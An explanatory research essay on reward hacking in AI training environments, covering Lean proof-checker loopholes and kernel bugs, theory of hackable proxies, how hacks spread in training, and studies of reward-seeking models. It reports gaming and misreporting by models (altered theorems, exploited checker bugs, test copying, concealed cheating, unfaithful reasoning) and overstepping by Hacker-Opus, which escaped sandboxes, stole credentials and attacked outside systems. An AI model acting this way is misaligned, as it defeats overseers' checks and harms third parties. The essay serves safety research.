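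Reading the statement can itself take a lot of work. The company Axiom has a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the most intricate definitions, and considers the proof's existence the best evidence that they are right. That is decent evidence for a theorem this hard, but a quick proof of a routine exercise could equally mean that the formal version is too weak.

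Xena also looked at 290 results that OpenAI published with Lean code. In about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. For one paper, on a conjecture open since 1960, the code proves only a corollary. A grader that rewarded a paper whenever its Lean code compiled would have rewarded even the papers whose main theorem is missing from the code.

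Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *NAVIER–STOKES LOST IN TRANSLATION*, argue that translating mathematical English faithfully into Lean is harder than the halting problem, because someone has to resolve the ambiguities. They also report that the Lean version of OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations does not correspond to the written proof. If the formal statement is right, this mismatch doesn't matter to a designer who only wants the theorem proved, because any proof that a sound kernel accepts establishes it. But an environment meant to teach a model to write correct proofs in English can't rely on Lean to grade them unless something else checks that the two versions match.

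### Axioms and editable files

Lean lets users leave gaps in a proof. The keyword `sorry` stands in for a missing proof, users can declare any statement an axiom, and a command called `native_decide` accepts the output of compiled code that the kernel has not checked. A grader therefore has to list the axioms that a proof depends on and reject any beyond Lean's three standard ones.

What else the agent can write in the file also matters. The Meituan LongCat team trained a 560-billion-parameter model to prove theorems, with Lean's verdict as part of the reward. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) describes obvious hacks the team had to screen out, such as proofs that altered the theorem's conditions or added the model's own axioms. When a model alters the theorem, Lean's kernel may be correct to accept the proof, because the proof is valid for the altered theorem. To screen out these hacks, the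 team used a program that compares the structure of the submitted file with the original statement.

The same model also learned to translate problems from English into Lean. Lean can check the grammar of a translation but not its meaning, so the team used another language model to filter out translations that changed the problem. This part of the grader has the usual weaknesses of a model judge.

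### Bugs in the checker

In versions of Lean before 4.20.0, the search command `apply?` could report success without giving the kernel a complete proof. Ammanamanchi and colleagues count at least three supposed proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained with reinforcement learning, that relied on this bug. DeepSeek's researchers had reported the exploit, according to *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026).

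Breitner (2026), who develops proof checkers for Lean, writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to. This is compatible with the DeepSeek case if the model stumbled on a command that seemed to work, though training would reinforce the command whether or not the model was trying to exploit a bug.

Bugs in the kernel are more serious, because anything can be proved from a contradiction. A single bug that allows a contradiction to be proved adds a false proof of every theorem to every environment that uses the kernel. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel dropped some unused parameters when it processed nested data types,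 so it never checked the ill-formed expression that Kumar's proof put there. According to Lean's release notes (2026), the bug could be exploited even with comparator, Lean's tool for judging untrusted proofs.

Kumar's proof also passed nanoda, a checker that other developers had written independently in another programming language. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, takes this as a reason to doubt the value of second checkers, and knows of no case where one caught an error that the main kernel missed. De Moura, who created Lean, draws the opposite conclusion, because the false proof needed a different bug in each program, and nanoda's developers had already fixed theirs. De Moura also had newer evidence that an OpenAI security model had found several more mistakes in the kernel, and nanoda caught every one. But Lean later fixed another kernel bug whose false proof nanoda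 did accept, so a second checker reduces the risk of accepting a false proof but doesn't eliminate it.

Errors can also occur outside the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a nonsensical proof that Lean's editor marked as correct because of a bug in a function for cutting up strings.

Lean's developers responded by proving a checker correct. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes this checker, con-leche, which comes with a proof that it can't accept a contradiction as long as ordinary set theory is consistent. The compiler that turns con-leche into machine code could still have bugs, so the developers translated con-leche into the language Rust, which uses a different compiler, and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm.

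### How mathematicians checked the Riemann proof

On November 20, 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Anthropic's Claude. It came as 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.) Their checks and those of Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, covered each of the weaknesses above:

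| Possible fault | Check |
|---|---|
| The formal statement is not the Riemann hypothesis | The statement was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it, and two independent tools confirmed that the proof's theorem is identical |
| The proof assumes something extra | It uses only the three standard axioms |
| A bug in one checker lets a false step through | Lean's own kernel, nanoda, lean4lean and con-leche all accepted it |
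| Code in the files interferes with the checking | The checkers read an exported copy that contains no runnable code |

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, repeated the main checks on other computers with the same result.

A training environment could use most of these safeguards. Con-leche took 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 threads to check the whole Riemann proof, and it can check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight. The exercises in a training run are far smaller. However, Lean4lean hit its default time limit on five of the 175,187 files and accepted them only after Sutherland raised the limit. In training, a limit like that would cause some valid proofs to be rejected.

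Vetting statements is harder to scale. The Riemann hypothesis is one short statement that specialists had reason to read closely, but an environment may need thousands of statements, many of them translated by a model.

A designer may also want a proof to be readable and illuminating, but a kernel gives every valid proof the same reward. Rubinstein's human-readable guide to the proof had reached 265 pages by November 22 and still reduced the theorem to thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove.

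### Isolation and smaller action spaces

Lean proofs can contain programs that run while Lean processes the file, and after the Collatz incident some users proposed restricting this. De Moura called the idea misguided because an attacker could still write the compiled files directly or alter the computer's memory. He thinks the kernel has to reject bad proofs by itself, in its own process.

Lean's reference manual recommends a tool called comparator for any proof that might be malicious, including unreviewed AI-generated proofs. The grader's owner first writes a trusted file with the statement and no proof. Comparator builds the model's solution inside a sandbox, exports the result as plain data, and checks the data outside the sandbox. It then confirms that the solution's statement matches the trusted one, including every definition used. The method still depends on a secure sandbox, a correct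 comparator, at least one checker without the relevant bug, and a trusted file that states what its author intended.

The same design works for code. In the sorting environment, the grader could run the function in a separate process and accept only plain numbers in return. An object that redefines equality would then be useless, because it could not leave that process. Each restriction removes some hacks and has its own cost:

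| Restriction | Hacks it removes | Hacks that remain | Cost in realistic tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can only submit text | Copying or editing the tests | Redefining equality, guessing a lookup table | The agent can't run or debug its work |
| The grader reads back only plain numbers | Redefining equality | Lookup tables, faulty bubble sorts | The result has to fit a fixed format |
| The function needs a proof | Lookup tables, faulty bubble sorts | Whatever the formal statement overlooks | Someone has to specify the task completely |

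Isolation is hardest when the result isn't a file. If the task is to configure a server, the grader has to examine a machine that the agent has changed. It can inspect a copy of the disk from outside, but it has to run the agent's work to find out whether the server answers requests. A small action space has a similar problem, because an agent that can only submit text can't learn to investigate an unfamiliar system, which developers want from many of these environments.

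### Parts proved correct

Instead of taking abilities away from the agent, a designer can prove that part of the environment behaves correctly whatever the agent does. Liang (2026), in *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software*, gives a miniature example from cryptography, where one party supplies numbers and another checks that they satisfy some equations. The aim is to output 1 if an input $x$ is zero and 0 otherwise. The untrusted party chooses a helper number $h$, and the equations are

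$$out = 1 - x h, \qquad x \cdot out = 0.$$

For $x = 5$, an honest party chooses $h = 1/5$ and gets 0. A cheat who chooses $h = 0$ gets 1, which satisfies the first equation but not the second, since $5 \times 1 \neq 0$. Without the second equation, the cheat would succeed. With both equations, no choice of $h$ lets a wrong output pass, because the second forces the output to be 0 when $x$ isn't zero, and the first forces it to be 1 when $x$ is zero. The check therefore accepts exactly what the designer intended.

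Larger programs can also be proved correct. Kirancodes's *who watches the watchers* discusses lean-zip, a compression program that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct. One of its main theorems concerns recovering the original data after compression. On its own, a requirement like that would make a poor grader, because a program that leaves the data unchanged also satisfies it.

A proof also covers only the part of a system that was verified. Liang reports that 105 million automated test runs on a verified program found no memory vulnerabilities, but did find a bug in Lean's runtime and a way to crash or stall an archive parser that nobody had verified. For Cedar, Amazon's language for access permissions, the developers prove security properties of a model written in Lean, then test whether the production code behaves like the model, according to Lean's website. Those tests can miss differences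 between the two. Similarly, if an environment builder verified the grader but not the website around it, the proof would not rule out flaws in the website.

### Rewards that are wrong but harmless

A grader may not need to be exactly right if its mistakes never lead the agent to behave worse. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) formalize this idea in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (also published as *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*). The *proxy* is the reward the designer writes down. It is *unhackable* on a set of policies if switching from one policy in the set to another never raises the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward.

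Their example is a robot that decides which of three rooms to clean. Each room has a fixed value, and the robot's reward is the sum over the rooms it cleans:

| True values (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy values | Hackable? | Deciding comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | Skipping the kitchen loses at most 1, and any gain in the proxy adds at least 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | The proxy prefers the attic (true value 1) to the bedroom and kitchen (2) |
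| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | The two least valuable rooms (2.5) are worth more than the kitchen (2) |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | The proxy prefers the attic and bedroom (2.5) to the kitchen (3) |

An unhackable proxy can still be unhelpful. In the first row, a robot that cleans the attic and bedroom already gets the highest possible proxy reward, so cleaning the kitchen as well would not increase it.

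The result in the first row also depends on the robot not acting at random. A robot that cleans only the kitchen gets a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 1. A robot that tosses a coin and cleans the attic on heads averages 0.5 on each. Switching from the kitchen to the coin toss raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward, so the pair is hackable once random choices are allowed.

Such a switch had to exist once every policy was available, because the two rewards rank the policies differently. Skalse and colleagues extend this result to many smaller sets of policies. A reward is *trivial* on a set of policies if all of them earn the same amount, and two rewards are *equivalent* if they rank the policies in the same order. If the set contains an open set (a policy and every policy close enough to it), any two non-trivial rewards that are unhackable on the whole set are equivalent.

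*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a geometric reason. At any policy, let $a$ and $b$ be the directions in which the two expected rewards rise fastest, scaled to length 1. If they differ, moving a little way in the direction $a - b$ raises one reward and lowers the other, because

$$a \cdot (a - b) = 1 - a \cdot b > 0, \qquad b \cdot (a - b) = a \cdot b - 1 < 0.$$

The only way to avoid this is for the two directions to agree wherever both exist, in which case the rewards rank all policies the same way. Considering only nearly optimal policies doesn't help, because the set of those policies also contains an open set.

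The theorem doesn't cover the policies that a language model can reach by changing its weights. Even a trillion weights are far too few to adjust the probabilities independently in every situation, so these policies contain no open set. But the geometric argument still applies to directions in the space of weights. Wherever the two rewards would change the weights in different directions, some small update helps one and hurts the other, though training may not make that update.

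For a finite set of policies, a non-trivial proxy can be unhackable without being equivalent to the true reward. A policy's *visit counts* record how often it is expected to take each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. If the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one line, such a proxy exists for any true reward. This is the original theorem with a small correction from *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*. The robot that makes definite choices has only eight policies, and the first and third rows of the table are examples of such proxies.

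The condition about the line is necessary. Suppose the robot can only clean the attic, and does so with probability 0, 0.5 or 1. If cleaning the attic has value $v$, the three policies earn 0, $0.5v$ and $v$. Every non-trivial reward ranks them in this order or the reverse, so two such rewards either rank all three policies the same way or are hackable.

The finite case does not describe real training, even though a run of 1,000 updates passes through only 1,001 policies. The theorem guarantees that a safe proxy exists for a known list of policies, but the designer has to choose the proxy before the run, when the list is unknown, and the proxy affects which policies the run reaches.

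### Inaccurate copies of the world

Even a perfect grader can reward the wrong policy if the environment is a poor copy of reality. For instance, clicking twice might be harmless on a replica of a booking website but make two bookings on the real site. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls two sets of transition rules *exploitable* if, with the same reward, one favors some policy $\pi$ over another policy $\pi'$ and the other favors $\pi'$ over $\pi$. On any set of policies that contains an open set, any two sets of rules that rank the policies differently are exploitable, unless one of them makes all policies equally good. The earlier guarantee for finite sets of policies does not carry over to transition rules, as the paper shows with a counterexample.

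It does offer a guarantee about small errors. Suppose that each step earns between 0 and 1, and let $\delta$ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sets of rules give to any outcome of a single action. The designer is willing to overlook reversals in which at least one of the two differences in value is no more than $\varepsilon$. Then no worse reversal is possible if the agent's effective horizon, roughly the number of steps over which rewards matter, is at most

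$$H(\varepsilon, \delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$ and an error of 1% per action, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Extending it to 101 steps, about ten times as long, requires an error a hundred times smaller, 0.01%. Agents that operate websites or computers may take hundreds of actions. The bound is tight, so $\delta$ alone gives no better guarantee, though a particular replica may do much better than the worst case.

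### Tasks that resemble proofs

A task is like formal proof if its result is a file, someone can state exactly what makes the file correct, and it doesn't matter how the agent produced it. Finding the factors of a large number qualifies, since the grader only has to multiply them and rule out trivial answers. Xiaomi's task of triggering a known software bug comes close, because the crash shows that the agent succeeded, provided the agent can't tamper with the machine that records it. Writing a program with a short, complete specification, such as a sorting function, also qualifies once models are good enough at proving that the program meets its specification.

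Rewarding only the intended behavior is harder for office tasks in databases, but part of the method still applies. A grader for deleting one record could compare the entire final database with the correct one, which would catch an agent that also deleted unrelated records. This works when only one final state is acceptable. If the task is to schedule a meeting at any convenient time, the designer has to describe all the acceptable states or accept that the grader will reject some correct solutions.

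Repairing a bug from a user's report is harder still. The report is usually incomplete, and auditors who ran the same kinds of tests disagreed about which differences made a patch wrong. A proof would settle whether a patch meets a specification, but someone would first have to decide what the program should do in cases the user never mentioned. Nobody knows how to write such a specification for a legal memo, a web page or an honest answer with the right number of caveats.

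## Whether the rewarded set determines what a trained model wants

Most graders will go on accepting some wrong answers, but many of these mistakes have no effect on a model in training. For example, the sorting environment rewards a function that fails only on [8, 6, 7], but training can't reinforce that function unless a model writes it. The main objection to treating the rewarded set as an environment's real objective is that the training algorithm uses only episodes that occur, and almost none of the episodes in the set ever will.

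### Rewarded, reachable and sampled episodes

After a batch of $n$ attempts, the basic change to the model's weights is

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat{A}_i\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau_i),$$

where $\hat{A}_i$ is the advantage of attempt $\tau_i$. An episode outside the batch adds nothing to the sum. Suppose two developers train the same model in the sorting environment with the same random draws, but one of them has added a line to the grader that rewards the answer "potato". If no attempt consists of that word, both graders assign the same rewards from beginning to end, and the two models finish with identical weights. The environments have different rewarded sets, but the models can't differ in anything they do or want.

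We therefore need to distinguish the rewarded set from two of its subsets. The *reachable* part contains the behaviors that the current policy is likely to produce at least once in the time available. The *sampled* part contains the episodes that have occurred. A language model gives almost every text some probability, however small, so what is reachable depends on the length of the run. If each attempt shows a kind of behavior $B$ with probability $P_\pi(B)$, a run of $N$ attempts can be expected to reach it when $N P_\pi(B)$ is about 1 or more. The chance of guessing the lookup table for the three sorting tests is about 1 in 17 trillion, so 100 million attempts would produce about 0.000006 such tables on average. If the agent can read the test file and copies from it once in 1,000 attempts, the same run would produce about 100,000 copied tables.

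The behaviors a model can reach also change as it learns. An agent might discover that looking around the file system helps it write correct functions, start doing so more often, and then come across the test file. So even if a hack hasn't occurred yet, an auditor can't assume it is out of reach.

Sampled episodes can also change behavior that never occurred in training, because the same weights produce all of a model's behavior. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* describes 8,993 tasks that vary in how much harm a hack would do. After models learned to imitate hacks that did minor harm, they hacked much more often on tasks where the harm was serious, even though the training examples contained no such hacks. A rewarded behavior that is never sampled has no effect on the model, but the model may still produce it later because it resembles something sampled.

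### When a sampled hack spreads

Once both hacks and correct answers occur, the grader rewards them equally, and something else has to decide which of them takes over. Moya and colleagues work this out for their idealized version of training. As before, $p$ is the probability that the grader accepts an answer and $q$ is the share of hacks among accepted answers. Let $z = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$, which rises whenever $q$ does. For each of the three groups of answers (correct answers, hacks and failures), take the direction in the space of weights that raises the group's log-probability fastest. Let $a$ be the direction for hacks minus the one for correct answers, and let $b$ be the direction for correct answers minus the one for failures. Then

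$$\dot{z} = p(1-p)\left(a \cdot b + q\,\|a\|^2\right).$$

The term $q\,\|a\|^2$ is the *hack bias*, the tendency of hacking to reinforce itself. It is never negative, and it grows with the share of hacks. The term $a \cdot b$ is the *correctness-to-hack leakage*, which can have either sign. It is positive when the changes that make correct answers more likely relative to failures also make hacks more likely relative to correct answers.

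Suppose the agent in the sorting environment can read the test file, and reading it helps the agent get the output format right. Then the agent reads the file more often before writing a correct function than before a failed attempt, and it always reads the file before copying a lookup table. Training encourages reading the file because doing so separates correct answers from failures. This favors sorting functions, but it favors lookup tables more, so the leakage is positive. If most failures are instead too short to contain an algorithm, training encourages longer code. This favors sorting functions over short hacks, so the leakage is negative.

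The simplest case has only three possible answers, one of each kind, with a separate adjustable number for each. The leakage is then −1 and the hack bias is $2q$, so

$$\dot{z} = p(1-p)(2q - 1).$$

The share of hacks grows if it is already above one half and shrinks if it is below. (In the earlier illustration, where each update doubled every accepted behavior, the ratio of hacks to correct answers stayed fixed. Ordinary gradient updates also favor whichever is already more common.)

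Shared weights can move this tipping point. In one of Moya and colleagues' simulated tasks, the grader made the same mistakes in three runs, but hacks started as a different share of the accepted answers in each. When hacks started at 10%, correctness rose along with the reward. When they started at 30%, their share still grew, which could not happen in the three-answer case, and correctness rose for a while and then fell. When they started at 50%, correctness fell throughout.

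### Rare hacks and hard tasks

Prime Intellect, a company that hosts reinforcement learning runs, measured how quickly a rare hack can spread. In Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a small Llama model with about one billion parameters trained for 100 steps, in batches of 128. One set of runs asked it for a story about an ancient forest. The grader secretly paid extra if the story contained a particular word, which the prompt never mentioned:

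| Word that earned the bonus | Stories containing it before training | Steps until half the stories contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |

Prime Intellect concludes that rarity slows the spread of a hack but does not prevent it. That seems right for these words, but all had appeared before training. The percentages fit counts out of 640 stories. If so, "Tuesday" appeared once, and the differences between the rarest words depend on one or two stories. At 0.16%, "Tuesday" would still come up about once every five steps. A word with a one-in-a-trillion chance would almost certainly never have appeared in the run's 12,800 attempts.

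The bonus for "Tuesday" also changed how often the model used words that the grader did not reward. The share of stories containing "iron" rose by 20 percentage points, and the share containing "seven" rose by 12, apparently because the model switched from fairy tales to adventure stories, where a weekday fits better.

In other runs, the prompt asked for short texts that met up to nine rules, such as avoiding commas or writing exactly five sentences, and the hidden bonus was for "silver". Prime Intellect varied only how the grader scored the visible rules:

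| Scoring of the visible task | Visible score during training | Steps until half the answers contained "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| Pass every rule | Stayed near 0 | 38 |
| Pass the easiest rule | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Pass any one rule | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all the rules | 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven rules | 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

The hack spread fastest when the visible task was impossible and slowest when the model could make steady progress on it. If every attempt gets the same visible score, any difference in reward comes from the hidden word. A rule against the letter "v" helped the hack even though "silver" breaks it, because the rule made the visible task harder. There is only one figure for each setup, so the gap between 47 and 51 steps may be chance, but 38 and 77 are far apart.

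Prime Intellect presents this as a reason to treat hacking as a problem of training dynamics as well as of badly specified rewards. The two views are compatible, because the grader had to reward "silver" before training could favor it, and how fast the word spread then depended on the visible task and the model.

### Whether reward becomes the goal

A model can learn to earn reward without wanting it. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it reliably chooses reward over the completed task when it can have only one. Turner argues that reinforcement learning doesn't generally produce such agents.

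If someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can, the robot's network is presumably processing facts about trash and cans at each press. The training therefore strengthens whatever computations the robot uses to recognize trash and pick it up. The robot may later learn that the button causes the training, but this gives it no reason to seize the button, because the training never reinforced a decision made for the sake of the button.

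Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce agents that pursue reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the agent earns reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected for the spread of genes, but most people don't make that their aim. Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will find the policy with the highest reward, but they assume that the agent tries everything. Turner points out that a real agent that tried every action at least once would quickly destroy itself.

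The robot example is weaker for language models, because their pretraining data includes a great deal about tests and graders. Turner acknowledges that pretraining changes an agent's initial computations but does not analyze the effect. OpenAI has since found training checkpoints of several frontier models reasoning explicitly about what the grader rewards. Turner's account implies that training will strengthen such reasoning if it precedes reward often enough. OpenAI calls a model *reward-seeking* if it represents its grader and adjusts its behavior to what it believes the grader rewards. This definition covers both a model that values approval for its own sake and one that uses approval to protect some other goal.

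*"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (Byrnes, 2025) makes nearly the opposite prediction. Byrnes calls a reward function *behaviorist* if it depends only on visible behavior and the state of the world, as almost all reward functions in the field do. Under such a function, there is no difference between punishing an agent for lying and punishing it for getting caught. The function consistently rewards "follow the rules unless you can get away with breaking them", but it rewards "follow the rules" inconsistently because some violations go unnoticed and earn reward.

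Some invented numbers make this concrete. Suppose honest work succeeds half the time, a cheat earns 1 if the monitor misses it and 0 otherwise, and the monitor misses one cheat in ten. Always working honestly earns 0.5 on average, and always cheating earns 0.1. Cheating only when the monitor would miss it, and working honestly the rest of the time, earns

$$0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.55.$$

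An agent may learn to avoid cheating only when it is observed, even though never cheating is a simpler rule. Byrnes argues that this exception shouldn't be hard to learn, since a game-playing program can easily learn to avoid the ghosts in Pac-Man except when they turn blue. Catching the agent in deliberate traps may not prevent this. A prisoner who has failed to escape several times has learned which attempts fail, but would probably still leave during a riot if the guards were gone and the front door was open.

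Byrnes writes mostly about a hypothetical AI that learns the way human brains do. The argument extends to language models only if their competence comes overwhelmingly from reinforcement learning, which Byrnes did not think was true in 2025. Byrnes also grants that reinforcement learning doesn't generally find the policy with the highest possible reward.

Much of the disagreement is about how far an agent will go beyond what it has practiced. A model that only repeats reinforced habits will rarely produce rewarded behaviors that were never sampled in training. But unsampled hacks still matter if the model understands its grader and makes plans, because it can then search for a behavior that would be rewarded and succeed on the first try, even if nothing like it occurred in training.

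### Different motives, same reward

Mallen and Shlegeris, in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, start from what these competing predictions have in common. We should expect a model to have motivations that lead to behavior that gets those same motivations selected. Quite different ones meet this condition, as the sorting environment illustrates:

| What the model wants | If the grader makes no mistakes | If the model can fool the grader | If there is no grader |
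|---|---|---|---|
| A function that sorts | Sorts | Sorts | Sorts |
| The reward | Sorts | Takes the easier way to pass | Has no particular reason to sort |
| To be deployed, for some other purpose | Sorts | Does whatever makes deployment likely | Sorts if it expects someone to check |

A perfect grader gives all three models full marks. So even if the rewarded set and the intended set were identical, successful training would not show which of these motives the model had. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* emphasizes that nearly identical behavior in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment. It also acknowledges that the behavioral selection model omits an important influence, which is how an AI's motives might change when it reflects on them.

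A flawed grader affects which motives have an advantage. If a hack always passes and an honest attempt at a sorting function passes half the time, a model that wants reward gets twice as much of it as one that wants a working function. This puts pressure on the model's motives, but other parts of training can strengthen or weaken that pressure.

### Giving permission to hack

One of those other parts is the wording of the prompt. In 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model in coding environments with known hacks. The model learned the hacks, then attempted sabotage and cooperated with malicious users on other tasks. The researchers prevented much of this wider misbehavior by telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable, a method called *inoculation prompting*. According to Particle News' *Anthropic study ties reward hacking to broad misalignment*, the method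 reduced the wider misbehavior by roughly 75–90%, although the model still hacked more than 99% of the time.

The grader rewarded the same hacks whether or not the task description permitted them, and the model used them nearly all the time. But the description evidently had a large effect on what the model learned from them. A likely explanation is that hacking without permission is disobedience, so rewarding it also strengthens whatever made the model willing to disobey, while hacking with permission is just following instructions.

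Permission may also affect whether a hack spreads. In Prime Intellect's runs with "silver", a prompt that allowed the model to optimize for any scoring pattern made the hack take off at step 51 instead of 64 in the one-billion-parameter model. In a three-billion-parameter model, the hack took off at step 66 without the prompt but did not take off within 100 steps with it. A prompt that told the models not to write about metals sped up the hack in both, possibly because the prompt itself contained related words. These models are so small that the results may not apply to larger ones.

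Hacking does not automatically lead to the wider misbehavior either. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment at the UK's AI Security Institute with four open models from the Olmo and GPT-OSS families. The environments accepted three hacks, including the object that redefines equality. When the prompt described the hacks and told the models not to use them, all four still learned to hack in most runs. In another version, the models learned about the hacks from about 70,000 synthetic documents and got no hints in the prompt. Both Olmo models then learned to hack, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

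The models that hacked did not become consistently misaligned. In the runs with the worst behavior, the average rate of misaligned answers was about 2% to 15%. Much of this came from one test, Frame Colleague, where rates reached 71%. Rates on most of the other tests were in the single digits. In two of the four models, the synthetic documents had already increased misalignment before any reinforcement learning, so hacking can't explain all of it.

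Golechha and colleagues also tried a penalty for straying from the original model. With a strong enough penalty, the larger Olmo model still hacked, but its written reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem, which would have misled an auditor who tried to infer the model's motives from it. This model also showed less misalignment than the version that reasoned openly about hacking.

### Hacker-Opus with and without a grader

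Qi and colleagues trained a model they call Hacker-Opus on 80 hackable environments. This is the closest thing so far to a direct test of how such environments affect a large model's motives. Anthropic chose environments that a model had hacked in at least one real training run or that reviewers had found to be hackable. The training used many real tasks and a large amount of reinforcement learning, and was meant to approximate what might have happened without the company's usual precautions.

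In simulations with a clear grader, Hacker-Opus went beyond the hacks from its training. It broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked other organizations' systems. It was willing to tamper with its own reward function and to give advice about making biological weapons if that would satisfy a grader. In one simulation, it was told that the internet was real and that nothing outside the exercise was a permitted target, but it attacked an outside system that it had described as real. In another, it read notes from an earlier agent that had stopped short of attacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for ethical reasons. Hacker-Opus confirmed that the site appeared to be real and then attacked it to get the answer key.

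The same model appeared aligned when a test had no clear grader, or no misaligned action that would earn a high reward. Qi and colleagues found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotaged research, or sought reward beyond the current episode. They describe it as seeking reward within the episode, and its reasoning often expressed a strong desire to satisfy the grader or get a high score.

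This is good evidence against a strong reading of Turner, in which trained models almost never aim at reward. It also doesn't match the worst case Byrnes describes, an agent that behaves well while looking for a chance to escape, although such an agent might also hide its plan in tests. Another language model simulated the results of every action, so nobody knows exactly how Hacker-Opus would behave on a real network. The researchers also picked the environments for their flaws, so hacks were probably much more common than in an ordinary run.

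The comparison with the starting model, which never made an unauthorized attack, shows that a low rate of bad behavior before training does little to prevent bad behavior after it.

### Why some new models cheat less

On December 1, 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan published the results of testing 20 models for cheating, and several of the newest models did very well. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that each variant runs five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary to reach the goal. For example, one agent freed up space in a shared cache by deleting a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

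Some of the results, including figures that Faisal and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) report, are:

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
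| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates. Every model faced the same scenarios and had the same cheats available, so the differences in the table come from the models' policies. These differences do not show that anyone's training environments have become harder to hack.

They also don't show steady improvement over time. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, which tested 13 earlier models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never used an exploit, and the highest rate for any model was 13.9%. The UK's AI Security Institute then tested five models on cybersecurity tasks in July 2026, and all five cheated. 茄子 (2026) gives rates in *最新安全评估报告* from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, which cheated in 67 of 475 runs. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that most of the models would not admit to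 cheating when asked. These tests used different tasks and different definitions of cheating, so a fall from 14.1% in one to 0.8% in another is weak evidence of improvement. The 0.8% could also come from a single scenario in which GPT-6.2 Astra cheats 20% of the time.

Developers could find out whether repairs to environments or changes in policies deserve more of the credit by running old and new models in old and repaired environments. Suppose the cheating rates were as follows (the numbers are invented):

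| | Old environments | Repaired environments |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | 5% |
| New model | 4% | 1% |

Here the repairs reduce cheating by a factor of four for each model, and the new policy reduces it by a factor of five in each set of environments. To measure the rewarded set more directly, the developers could also tell a strong model to cheat in both the original and the repaired environments. If it succeeds equally often in both, something other than the repairs explains the new model's low rate of cheating in the repaired environments.

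A model's training history makes its cheating rate on Gray Swan's test harder to interpret. Anthropic repaired or removed flawed training environments in the spring of 2026, so its later models had fewer hacks to learn. It also found evidence that environments designed to teach aligned behavior can substantially reduce hacking and reward seeking. Both changes would lower the rate. To measure their effects separately, a developer would have to train copies of the same model with only one change each. More capable models may also cheat less because they can finish more of the tasks honestly.

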